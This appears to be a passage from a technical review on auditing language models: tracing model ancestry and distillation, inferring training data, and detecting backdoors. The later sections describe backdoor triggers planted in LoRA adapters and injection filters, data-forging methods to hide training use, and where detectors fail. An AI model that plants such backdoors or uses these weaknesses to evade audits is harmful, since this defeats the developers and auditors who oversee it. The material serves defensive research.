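In July 2025, Yoon and colleagues, who publish as HonestAGI, started a public dispute by using the layer-by-layer fingerprint to argue that Huawei had built its newly released Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B. Pangu Pro MoE has 72 billion weights and is a mixture of experts (MoE), a design in which each layer has several alternative feed-forward blocks and sends each token to only some of them. Yoon and colleagues argued that Huawei had upcycled Qwen, which means copying an ordinary model's weights into a mixture of experts and training it further.

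Their main evidence was an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' curves, ranging from 0.867 for the query matrices to 0.973 for the output matrices. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the technology site TMTPost that the accusers also cited a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published code.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim the next day. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had used other open-source code. That could explain the copyright notice, because a developer can reuse code without reusing weights.

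One objection to the 0.927 figure is that unrelated models may share the pattern, and Yoon and colleagues' own results give this some support. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, although those models differ in size and most presumably started from separate random weights. A similar design and training recipe might therefore be enough to produce a high score. Cisco's *models dont have passports* gives the same warning about a study of 46 Nemotron models from NVIDIA. Qwen models made up 14.9% of the whole catalogue, but 28.1% of the closest matches for Nemotron models built on Qwen weights and 20.4% of the closest matches for NVIDIA's own designs.

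The fingerprint's good score on LeaFBench only weakly supports the accusers' case, because the benchmark has no upcycled models. Yoon and colleagues also say that the fingerprint survived the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported for Pangu, but their argument is circular because they assume that Pangu descends from Qwen.

The accusation remains unproven. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, and Zhang and Goldstein still listed Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin" in February 2026. A match between individual units would be much stronger evidence than similar curves, because a shared training recipe wouldn't produce such a match.

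### Distillation

A developer can also take a great deal from another model through distillation, which means training a student model on the teacher model's answers without copying any of its weights. The student has its own starting weights, so its weights don't line up with the teacher's, and Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent. Comparing weights therefore can't settle accusations like OpenAI's in February 2026 that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled American models.

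Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for distillation in the probabilities a student assigns to text. The auditor asks several candidate teachers the same questions and measures how surprising their answers are to the student $S$ and to a reference model $R$, ideally an earlier version of the student. The score for an answer $y$ is

$$f(y) = \ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)$$

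where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token. The teacher with the highest average score is the main suspect. Without the reference, the method would favour any teacher whose answers are easy to predict. This approach needs the models' output probabilities but not their weights, so it isn't an internal statistic in the strict sense.

The researchers distilled three teachers into four small models and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. Using the student's probabilities alone worked for only two of the seven students taught by Llama and none of the others. In one set of runs, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to be distilled from it. When the researchers used only R1's final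 answers and left out its reasoning, the method failed for all seven. This seriously limits the method because many closed models don't show their reasoning or show only a summary.

Deciding whether any distillation took place is harder. Rawat and colleagues did this by setting a threshold on the gap between the top two candidates. Their decisions were 83% accurate on students they had not used to set the threshold, and a stricter test for confirming distillation produced no false positives. When they instead left out a teacher, the situation an auditor faces with a new teacher, accuracy fell to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. The stricter test also wrongly named a teacher for 5 of the 19 students.

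A teacher's owner can prepare for distillation by watermarking its output, giving its word choices a hidden statistical pattern that a student may pick up. *Watermark Basins* (2026) found that students learned about as much from watermarked answers as from ordinary ones, so watermarking alone doesn't discourage copying. Rawat and colleagues note that later training can often weaken or remove these watermarks. For image models, *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) instead constructs special inputs and picks the candidate teacher whose outputs on those inputs best match the student's.

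Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three models of disputed origin. Using the preview version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B as the reference, the method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of the final version. The release dates are consistent with this, since R1 appeared between the two versions. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. R1 also favored unusual typographic characters, as did models the researchers had distilled from o1. The researchers call these findings preliminary, partly because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. The third model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, has no suitable earlier version, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, a much older model, as the reference. The result pointed to DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview, but they describe it as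 highly uncertain.

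## Can an auditor tell which data a model was trained on?

A model built from another model's weights resembles it across billions of numbers, but training on one document changes those numbers only slightly, and the developer then trains on millions more. Whether an auditor can support a claim about the training data therefore depends on how strong the claim is. The weakest claim is that certain data would have had much the same effect on the model as the data the developer used. A stronger claim is that the developer probably used a particular text. The strongest, which a court might ask for, is proof that the developer did or didn't use it.

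### Finding data with the same effect

An auditor with a fine-tuned model and its base can search public text for documents that would have moved the weights the same way. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, built a method for this called SELECT. Each training step moves the weights against the slope of the loss, so for a document $x$, base weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuned weights $\theta_f$, the score

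$$s(x) = -\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

is high when training on $x$ would push the base model towards the fine-tuned one.

SELECT picks documents one at a time, taking account of the combined push on the weights from those it already has, because the documents with the highest scores tend to resemble one another and work badly as a set. Suppose the weight difference points along (1, 1), two similar documents each push the weights by (3, 0), and a third pushes them by (0, 2). The scores are 3, 3 and 2. The two top documents together push by (6, 0), which is 45 degrees off, while one of them plus the third pushes by (3, 2), which is only 11 degrees off. To save computation, SELECT uses only the gradients of the model's last layer. It evaluates them at several points on a straight line between the two sets of weights, as a substitute for the intermediate versions that the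 auditor doesn't have.

Morris and colleagues assume that the auditor has both sets of weights and knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. Knowing the optimiser seems to matter less than the rest. A test on a Llama model covered nine combinations of optimisers, most of them mismatched, and SELECT beat random selection in all nine.

For the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million weights, on 10,000 examples of each of three sorting tasks. The fine-tuned model then labelled 10,000 Wikipedia passages. SELECT chose 1,000 of these, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models.

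| Task | Random passages | SELECT's passages | Real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopaedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

Choosing the highest-scoring passages without considering their combined push gave only 48.0% on the news task, well below random selection. The researchers also tested SELECT on models fine-tuned to predict ordinary web text, measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a 3-billion-weight Llama model, SELECT's passages gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random passages and 2.01 for the real data. With the 1-billion-weight version, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the passages with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63, without using the weight difference.

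None of the chosen Wikipedia passages came from the real training data, and they were hardly more similar to it than random passages were. On the news task, their measured distance from the training data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. When the researchers mixed the real data into the pool, SELECT's choices were closer to it, so the method might help to locate a leaked dataset. Otherwise, its output supports a claim about as coarse as the corpus-mixture predictions made from weights alone. It suggests what kind of data would work for training, but an auditor would be wrong to present the chosen documents as the training set.

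### Membership inference from the loss

Membership inference means deciding whether a given text was in a model's training data. The simplest test uses the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text better after training on it. But *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard. A standard copyright notice could have a very low loss even in a model that was never trained on that particular copy.

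*Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes one correction, which is to compare the model's loss on the text with a reference model's loss, as Rawat and colleagues' distillation test does. The ideal reference is the same model trained without the text. Other corrections need no reference model. The zlib attack compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, and Min-K% uses only the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities. All these methods use the model's output probabilities rather than its internals.

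Early results looked impressive because the test sets were flawed. One widely used set, WikiMIA, took Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from after 2023 as unseen text. The two groups also differ in subject and style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in the articles, without using the language model. It identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best published attack. Removing unseen texts that overlap with the training data can introduce a similar flaw. A word-based classifier reached an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some test sets cleaned this way.

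Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using the order of training. Developers shuffle their data, so text used to train a model just before a version is saved differs only by chance from text used afterwards. On Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, six published attacks had AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) found somewhat more signal. They tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, after matching the seen and unseen texts for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best average AUROC was 0.68, and zlib, one of the oldest and simplest attacks, reached it. The more effective attacks averaged 0.86 on problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets but only 0.59 on everything else, and the number of times each text occurred in training didn't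 explain the gap. Without this matching, scores shifted by as much as 0.42, some up and some down, so a badly built test set can make an attack look either better or worse than it is.

### The strongest attacks

An auditor with unlimited computing power would probably use LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack. The auditor trains many reference models, some with a given text and some without it, and checks which group's losses on that text better match the suspect model's loss. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 models to test this, with 128 reference models for each attack. For models of 10 million to 1 billion weights that were trained on their data once, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. The attack was stronger when data was repeated, with an AUROC of 0.744 for a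 model trained twice on half the data, compared with 0.620 for one trained once on all of it. Even among the 1,000 texts that the attack ranked most likely to be in one model's training data, 287 were not in it.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-controlled experiment. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and recipe for OLMo 2 1B, so the researchers could repeat the last 50 billion tokens of the model's training before fine-tuning. They made 7,814 pairs of similar documents, randomly chose one document from each pair, and put it into the training data in place of some of the original text. The institute's own model was trained on the same data apart from these replacements, so it served as a nearly ideal reference.

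For the 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model and the winner appeared once, the AUROC was 0.767. But the attack detected only 3.8% of the documents used in training at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. Adjusting for the noise in each document's score raised the 3.8% to 8.8%. No attack without a reference model detected more than 1.6% at the 1% rate. If the developer had used only one in 500 candidate documents, more than 99% of those the unadjusted attack flagged at the 1% rate would be false positives.

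Setting a separate cut-off for each source of text helped, particularly for short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The attack caught 52% of these posts and 5.5% of full scientific papers. The table gives the overall results with separate cut-offs. It also gives the number of matched pairs an auditor would need for an 80% chance of detecting that the developer used a whole collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

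| Reference model | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public version from before the last 50 billion tokens | 0.603 | 2.8% | 87 |
| Model retrained on the data in a different order | 0.745 | 8.2% | 14 |
| Same model without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 16.5% | 13 |

A publisher with hundreds of articles is thus in a much better position than someone who wrote only one, provided the publisher also has comparable articles that the model can't have seen. This condition is hard to meet, and it matters because training on the inserted scientific papers also made the model better at predicting other scientific papers it had never seen. This side effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a given paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unseen papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in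 more than 99.9% of trials that the developer had trained on the papers.

Repetition made detection easier here too. At a 1% false-positive rate, the share of scientific papers detected rose from 6% for papers inserted once to 41% for those inserted four times and 79% for those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level. Turning the model into a chat assistant removed little of the evidence, since 89% of the average effect on the loss remained after the institute's full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

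### Membership inference from internal signals

An auditor with the weights can look at more than the loss. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, argues that auditors can make stronger inferences when they can observe gradients, weights or activations. *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs* (2025) looks for differences in which neurons activate when text is familiar. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns, and *G-Drift MIA* (2026) uses how a gradient step shifts the model's internal features.

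Activations could plausibly reveal more about pretraining data than the loss does, because the output probabilities discard most of what the model computes. But recent controlled tests provide little evidence on this. Shi and colleagues assumed that the auditor couldn't see the weights, and Banaei and colleagues tested only attacks based on output probabilities. One of the six attacks in *CheckMIABench*, called MoPe, does use the weights, by adding noise to them and measuring how the loss changes. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 2.5% of the training texts on the smallest model and no more than 1.5% on the larger ones. The question therefore remains open. Flawed test sets badly misled researchers about the loss, so a high score from an internal signal means little until someone repeats it on matched texts.

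### Why a membership score isn't proof

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue from four premises that better attacks wouldn't prove that a model was trained on particular data.

1. To prove that a developer used a text $x$, the auditor must show that the test would rarely accuse a developer who hadn't used it.
2. This false-positive rate is a probability over the models that the developer might have trained without $x$.
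3. The auditor can't train such models, because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact method, and couldn't afford to anyway.
4. Trying the test on other texts, with the one model available, doesn't give the same probability.

It follows that the auditor can't put a limit on the false-positive rate, and so has no proof. In symbols, if $D$ is the developer's data, $T$ the test's score and $S$ the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the auditor needs

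$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f\sim\text{Train}(D\setminus\{x\})}\left[T(f,x)\in S\right]$$

in which $x$ stays fixed and the model $f$ varies. Researchers usually estimate the rate with $f$ fixed and $x$ varying.

Zhang and colleagues discuss workarounds for this. Using texts published after the model's cut-off date reintroduces the WikiMIA flaw. Texts from just before and just after the cut-off are more alike, but they help only with claims about that short period, and a developer's stated cut-off may be inaccurate. An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts, but publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the published version a far higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne,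 because Wikipedia covers Harry Potter extensively.

Even the meaning of "in the training data" is unclear for text that people copy and adapt. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training set may overlap heavily with texts inside it. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that these attacks often flag unseen examples that closely resemble training examples. They imagine an auditor presenting such an attack in court, and the accused company discrediting it by showing the judge these mistakes.

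The premise most open to challenge is that nobody can train the comparison models. It holds for closed models, but Banaei and colleagues' results show that when the developer has published everything, a retrained reference works nearly as well as an ideal one. A regulator who could demand the data might be able to train a similar reference. But Banaei and colleagues could trust their false-positive rates because documents had been included in the training set at random, and no developer chooses training data that way. Even under this argument, an auditor can still use a high score as a reason to investigate further.

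### Forged training histories

A developer accused of using a text might answer with a training log, which lists the batches of examples in order and the weights after each step. A checker can start from any saved set of weights, rerun the next step and compare the result with the log. The two need not match exactly, because computers round numbers and may add them in a different order each time.

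Thudi and colleagues, in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), showed that such a log could be false, since a different dataset can produce nearly the same weights. They called this forgeability. Each training step depends on the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average, just as 1 and 5 have the same average as 2 and 4. To hide a text, the developer replaces every batch that contains it with one that doesn't but has almost the same average gradient. They proved that if batches come from the same source and are large enough, a replacement within any given tolerance almost certainly exists. In practice, they drew many random batches and kept the one with the closest average gradient. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) used forging as a defence against accusations based on membership inference.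 If forging works, a log can't prove that a developer left a text out.

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* that these forgeries are not close enough to escape detection. In networks of 1,601 to 5.7 million weights, honest reruns at standard precision differed by no more than about one millionth. When a forger had to replace a whole batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest one, so a checker with a sensible tolerance would notice. They also proved that a perfect forgery is impossible for a fully connected network trained on one example at a time. With larger batches there can be infinitely many exact forgeries, but the ones they could construct contained values that no real image can have, and they conjecture that finding a valid one is computationally infeasible. *The Measure of Deception* (2025)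 cites a further result that small rounding errors can grow during training until precise replication becomes infeasible.

This reply is convincing for small networks and less so for language models. In bfloat16, the number format most language models use, honest logs produced larger errors, and the errors from whole-batch forgeries were only about 100 times larger than those. When the forger replaced one example in a batch of 100, the error was sometimes no larger than an honest log's. Larger batches make a single replacement harder to notice, and a developer accused of training on one book would want to replace only a small part of the data. A strict tolerance could also reject honest logs, because rerunning them on a different type of chip increases the error.

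The reply works only if the developer kept a detailed log and hands it over. An auditor who has only the final weights has no training steps to rerun, so they can't catch even a crude forgery this way.

### Planted strings

Owners of data can get much better evidence if they prepare before publishing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a news site could choose a random string from a large set $\mathcal{X}$ and hide it in the code of an article's web page. Later, the owner or an auditor computes the model's loss on the real string and on the alternatives, and ranks them from lowest to highest. If the training had nothing to do with the choice of string, the real one had no better chance of a low loss than any other, so

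$$\Pr(\text{the real string ranks among the lowest } k) \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

With 1,000 possible strings, the real one has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten lowest by luck. Like the permutation test for shared ancestry, this test doesn't require training another model. The string must also be meaningless and hidden, so that people don't quote it on other pages that the developer might collect instead.

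The bound limits false accusations but doesn't show how often the test succeeds. Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that a string that appears only once may leave too faint a trace, so an owner would do better to repeat it across many pages. Repetition also makes the string easier for a developer to spot and remove. Planting strings now won't help detect the use of text that developers have already collected.

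Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An owner can watermark text, as for detecting distillation, by slightly favouring a secret, randomly chosen part of the vocabulary. They report that this can work when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. An auditor can also try to make the model reproduce a long, distinctive passage, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But most training text is harder to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the texts their attack had correctly identified with the most confidence and estimated how hard each would be to extract. Even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so failing to extract a text is very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

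## Do backdoor detectors work on language models and unfamiliar attacks?

An auditor who wants to know whether a model hides a backdoor can train a meta-classifier on other models, some clean and some with known backdoors. Whole language models are expensive to train in large numbers, but LoRA adapters take far less compute, so researchers can train enough of them for a meta-classifier to learn from. An auditor can also compute the weight difference, $\Delta W = BA$, from the adapter without the base model, unless the owner has merged the adapter into the model.

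### Spectral features of an adapter

Many adapter detectors reduce each $\Delta W$ to a few statistics of its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, ordered from largest to smallest. The reasoning is that a backdoor is a very simple rule, which training might store in one or two strong directions, whereas an ordinary task should change the model in many directions.

The leading singular values can serve as features as they stand. The energy, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$, measures the overall size of the change. Two further features describe how the change is spread across directions:

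$$C=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_i\sigma_i}\qquad\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\quad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The concentration $C$ is the strongest direction's share of the total. The entropy $H$ is low when a few directions dominate and high when the directions are about equally strong.

Suppose one adapter matrix has singular values 8, 1 and 1, and another has 4, 3 and 3. Both sets add up to 10, so the concentration, which is the largest value's share of the total, is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The entropy of the first is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64. The entropy of the second is 1.09, just below the maximum for three values, ln 3 = 1.10. If backdoors concentrate the change, the first adapter is more suspicious.

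In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built a detector on this idea for three base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each with 2 to 3 billion weights. The detector uses only the 21st layer, where it computes five numbers for each of the four attention matrices: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the concentration, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are extreme. Logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted features, combines these 20 numbers into a score. For each base model, they trained a separate detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. All three detectors classified every test adapter correctly.

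The researchers could sometimes also tell from the weights what the backdoor did. The attack made models write "HACKED". The researchers converted the strongest direction of one Llama weight matrix into a ranked list of tokens. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the first token related to "HACK" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, the top 20 usually contained no such token.

The 100% accuracy is limited evidence because the detectors were tested only on new examples of the two attacks they were trained on. In both the training and test sets, the backdoored adapters responded to either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", with the same range of poisoning rates. There were no false alarms, but with only 50 clean test adapters per base model, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The most useful kind of feature also differed between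 base models, with concentration best for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma.

### Changing the base model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a weight statistic that worked perfectly on one base model and failed on a larger one. The study's adapters turn a language model into a filter that labels prompts as benign or as injections (attempts to hijack an AI system). The backdoored ones also learned to label an injection as benign if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which looks like a reference to a technical standard. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones made the attack succeed 100% of the time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95%. The clean and backdoored adapters learned the same task with the same settings, so comparing them is fairer than comparing adapters for different tasks.

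Lelle's best feature measures how unevenly training changed the model. It takes the size of the change in each of 196 matrices, adjusts for the matrix's dimensions, and computes the standard deviation of the results. On Qwen 1.5B, all 30 backdoored adapters scored higher than all four clean ones (AUROC 1.00), but the lowest backdoored score was only about 1% above the highest clean score.

On Qwen 2.5 7B, with four clean and 19 backdoored adapters, the same feature had an AUROC of 0.645. Lelle tried 19 features, and none exceeded 0.70. The backdoor worked at least as well in the larger model as in the smaller one, but it shifted the feature by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model. In the larger model, the random seed used in training affected the feature more than the backdoor did.

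On Llama 3.2 1B, the original feature scored 0.56, but the average size of the change perfectly separated the three clean adapters from the three backdoored ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless feature would separate the two groups perfectly by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in ten, and Lelle had several features to choose from.

Cut-offs didn't carry over between adapters of different ranks either. The cut-off set on rank-16 adapters missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but would need labelled adapters of that rank to set a new cut-off.

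Lelle's results also count against the idea that backdoors concentrate the change. Features measuring concentration had AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.64 on Qwen 1.5B, close to guessing, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues got averages of 0.75 to 0.83 from concentration alone. The two studies used different tasks and triggers, so both results may hold for their own adapters, but if so, neither study has found a general signature of a backdoor.

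Testing behaviour carried over better to other base models. Lelle put about 40 phrases in front of injection prompts and looked for any that changed the filter's answers unusually often. Cut-offs set on Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all 11 adapters tried on the other two base models. But the method depends on the choice of phrases. When none resembled the trigger, it caught 83% to 87% of the backdoored Qwen 1.5B adapters without false alarms, and one of its two statistics failed completely on a different trigger.

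### Changing the attack

An attacker can use a backdoor that the detector's maker never saw. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters, using a library of 13,300 adapters that Sun and colleagues released in 2025 with their detector, PEFTGuard. The main test uses four attacks on Llama 2 7B adapters that sort news articles by topic. The trigger is a fixed sentence in InsertSent, rare words in RIPPLE, a particular sentence structure in Syntactic, and a writing style in StyleBkd.

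PEFTGuard feeds the raw weight differences of the query and value matrices, about a billion numbers for one of these adapters, into a convolutional network. Z-PEFT, Pitzalis and colleagues' detector, computes 16 spectral features, including all those defined above, for each attention head. It feeds the resulting numbers, about 49,000 in total, into logistic regression. Computing features head by head should keep small local changes from disappearing into an average over the whole matrix.

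The researchers trained each detector on one attack and tested it on all four. Each cell gives Z-PEFT's AUROC first and PEFTGuard's second.

| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLE | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.999 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.670 | 0.917 / 0.845 | 0.882 / 0.718 |
| RIPPLE | 0.903 / 0.851 | 0.998 / 1.000 | 0.776 / 0.828 | 0.894 / 0.795 |
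| Syntactic | 0.880 / 0.892 | 0.601 / 0.722 | 1.000 / 0.998 | 0.959 / 0.849 |
| StyleBkd | 0.952 / 0.965 | 0.872 / 0.662 | 0.996 / 0.986 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

Both detectors always scored at least 0.996 on the attack they were trained on. On unseen attacks, Z-PEFT averaged 0.872 and PEFTGuard 0.815. The Z-PEFT detector trained on Syntactic scored 1.000 on that attack but 0.601 on RIPPLE, so testing a detector on its training attack doesn't show whether it will recognise others. Detectors trained on either Syntactic or StyleBkd worked well on the other, perhaps because both attacks rework the whole text instead of inserting something into it. But an auditor who doesn't know which attack was used can't tell which of these scores to expect.

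Pitzalis and colleagues also tested a version of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' method that lumps the attention matrices together and uses five features. It averaged 0.479 on unseen attacks, slightly below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It also scored below 0.5 on RIPPLE and Syntactic after training on those same attacks, so unfamiliar triggers don't fully explain its poor results. The 20-feature version might do better, but it can't be fully tested with the library, which stores only two of the four matrices that version uses.

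Training on several attacks helped. When Z-PEFT was trained on three of the four attacks and tested on the fourth, its AUROC ranged from 0.910 to 0.989. PEFTGuard's ranged from 0.802 to 0.884, although the researchers had capped its training at 24 hours, enough for fewer than three passes through the data. Training Z-PEFT took about half an hour.

More variety in the training set didn't solve the problem. The researchers trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of four datasets, six attacks, five kinds of adapter and ranks from 8 to 2,048. Its AUROC was 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds in the mixture, but only 0.635 on Alpaca, an attack they had left out, even though the mixture contained another attack built on related data. On that related attack at an unseen rank, the mixed detector scored 0.887, while a detector trained on that attack alone scored 0.9999.

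The worst result was on AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others. When Z-PEFT was trained without any AdaLoRA adapters, its AUROC on them was 0.263, so it usually ranked clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones. An auditor who knew this could reverse the ranking, but would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to find out. Z-PEFT relied mainly on concentration and kurtosis for RIPPLE, while another measure of how many directions the change uses was especially important for AdaLoRA.

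### TrojAI's language-model rounds

Researchers have much less evidence on whole language models. TrojAI held its first round on large language models in April 2024. The round's official page, NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, lists only two training models, both with backdoors. The hidden test set had 12 models, half of them with backdoors. All were versions of Llama 2 7B, some fully fine-tuned and some trained with LoRA. Each backdoor made the model answer a trigger phrase with a fixed reply.

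Four teams reached an AUROC of 1.00. The winning method, BAIT, looks for the fixed reply instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoored model answers every triggered prompt with "Click this link for more information". Training on that sentence makes each word a strong predictor of the next. If the auditor supplies an ordinary prompt and forces the answer to begin with "Click", the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer, across a set of ordinary prompts. It flags the model if some continuation stays very likely whatever the prompt.

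Reese and colleagues report that BAIT's developers tested it on 125 models and got an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger. But BAIT uses only output probabilities, and three of the 125 were closed OpenAI models whose weights the developers did not have. Its success is therefore not evidence that a language model's weights reveal a backdoor. BAIT also depends on the backdoor having a fixed reply, and an attacker could train a model to write subtly insecure code that differs each time.

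In the second round, in October 2024, the submitted detectors had AUROCs below 0.6. The models had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the trigger only as inducing incorrect behaviour, so it is unclear whether these backdoors had fixed replies that a method like BAIT could find. Reese and colleagues didn't analyse which kinds of model were hardest, because the detectors did too badly for the comparison to be informative.

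They conclude that weight analysis generally works best on smaller models with a reference collection, and much worse on large, complex ones, where a backdoor's effect on the weights becomes statistically insignificant. Lelle's result on Qwen 7B fits this. The programme did not cover language models with more than about 7 billion weights, and many current open models are far larger.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

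TrojAI normally tested detectors on backdoors that worked nearly every time. But a backdoor that works one time in three may be good enough for an attacker if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly. Such a backdoor may also need fewer poisoned examples and leave a fainter trace.

Reese and colleagues report a test of the detectors on models that the evaluators had trained but rejected because their backdoors were too weak. The first part used small question-answering models from an August 2023 round. To enter that round, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer when the trigger was present. Most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. When the evaluators reran every detector submitted by March 2024, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05, so the detectors had evidently learned something that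 didn't depend on a strong backdoor.

The second part tested weaker backdoors. In the April 2024 language-model round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators collected 12 models that behaved normally on ordinary prompts but whose triggers all fell short of that mark. They reran the best detectors from the four teams with perfect scores on these models. The results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a good estimate of how far performance falls, but they show that a perfect score on strong backdoors doesn't guarantee success on weaker ones.

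### Probes on activations

An auditor who can run the model may do better with activations than with weights. A difference-of-means probe subtracts the mean activation on inputs where the backdoor is inactive from the mean on inputs where it is active. This gives a direction $d$, computed the same way as the refusal direction. The probe scores a new activation $h$ by the dot product $d\cdot h$.

Suppose the average activations are (4, 1) with the backdoor active and (1, 2) without it, so that $d$ is (3, −1). A new activation of (5, 1) scores 14 and one of (1, 3) scores 0, so the first looks much more like the active group.

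TrojAI's evaluators trained such probes on 40 models made for the April 2024 round, including some that had failed its entry requirements. They built a probe for every backdoor at every layer, using text with and without the known trigger. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. These figures are slightly inflated because the evaluators picked the best layer using the test data. The best scores changed little when they added the trigger's last word to the clean texts so that the probe couldn't just spot that word. Most probes reached full performance by about the fourth layer.

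Backdoors were easiest to detect when the training data placed the reply immediately after the trigger, with an average of 0.998. The average was 0.865 when the reply could appear anywhere after the trigger.

Unlike the other scores in this section, these measure how well the probe distinguishes triggered inputs from ordinary ones in a model already known to have a backdoor. Building the probe requires the trigger, and an auditor who has the trigger doesn't need a probe to learn that the backdoor exists.

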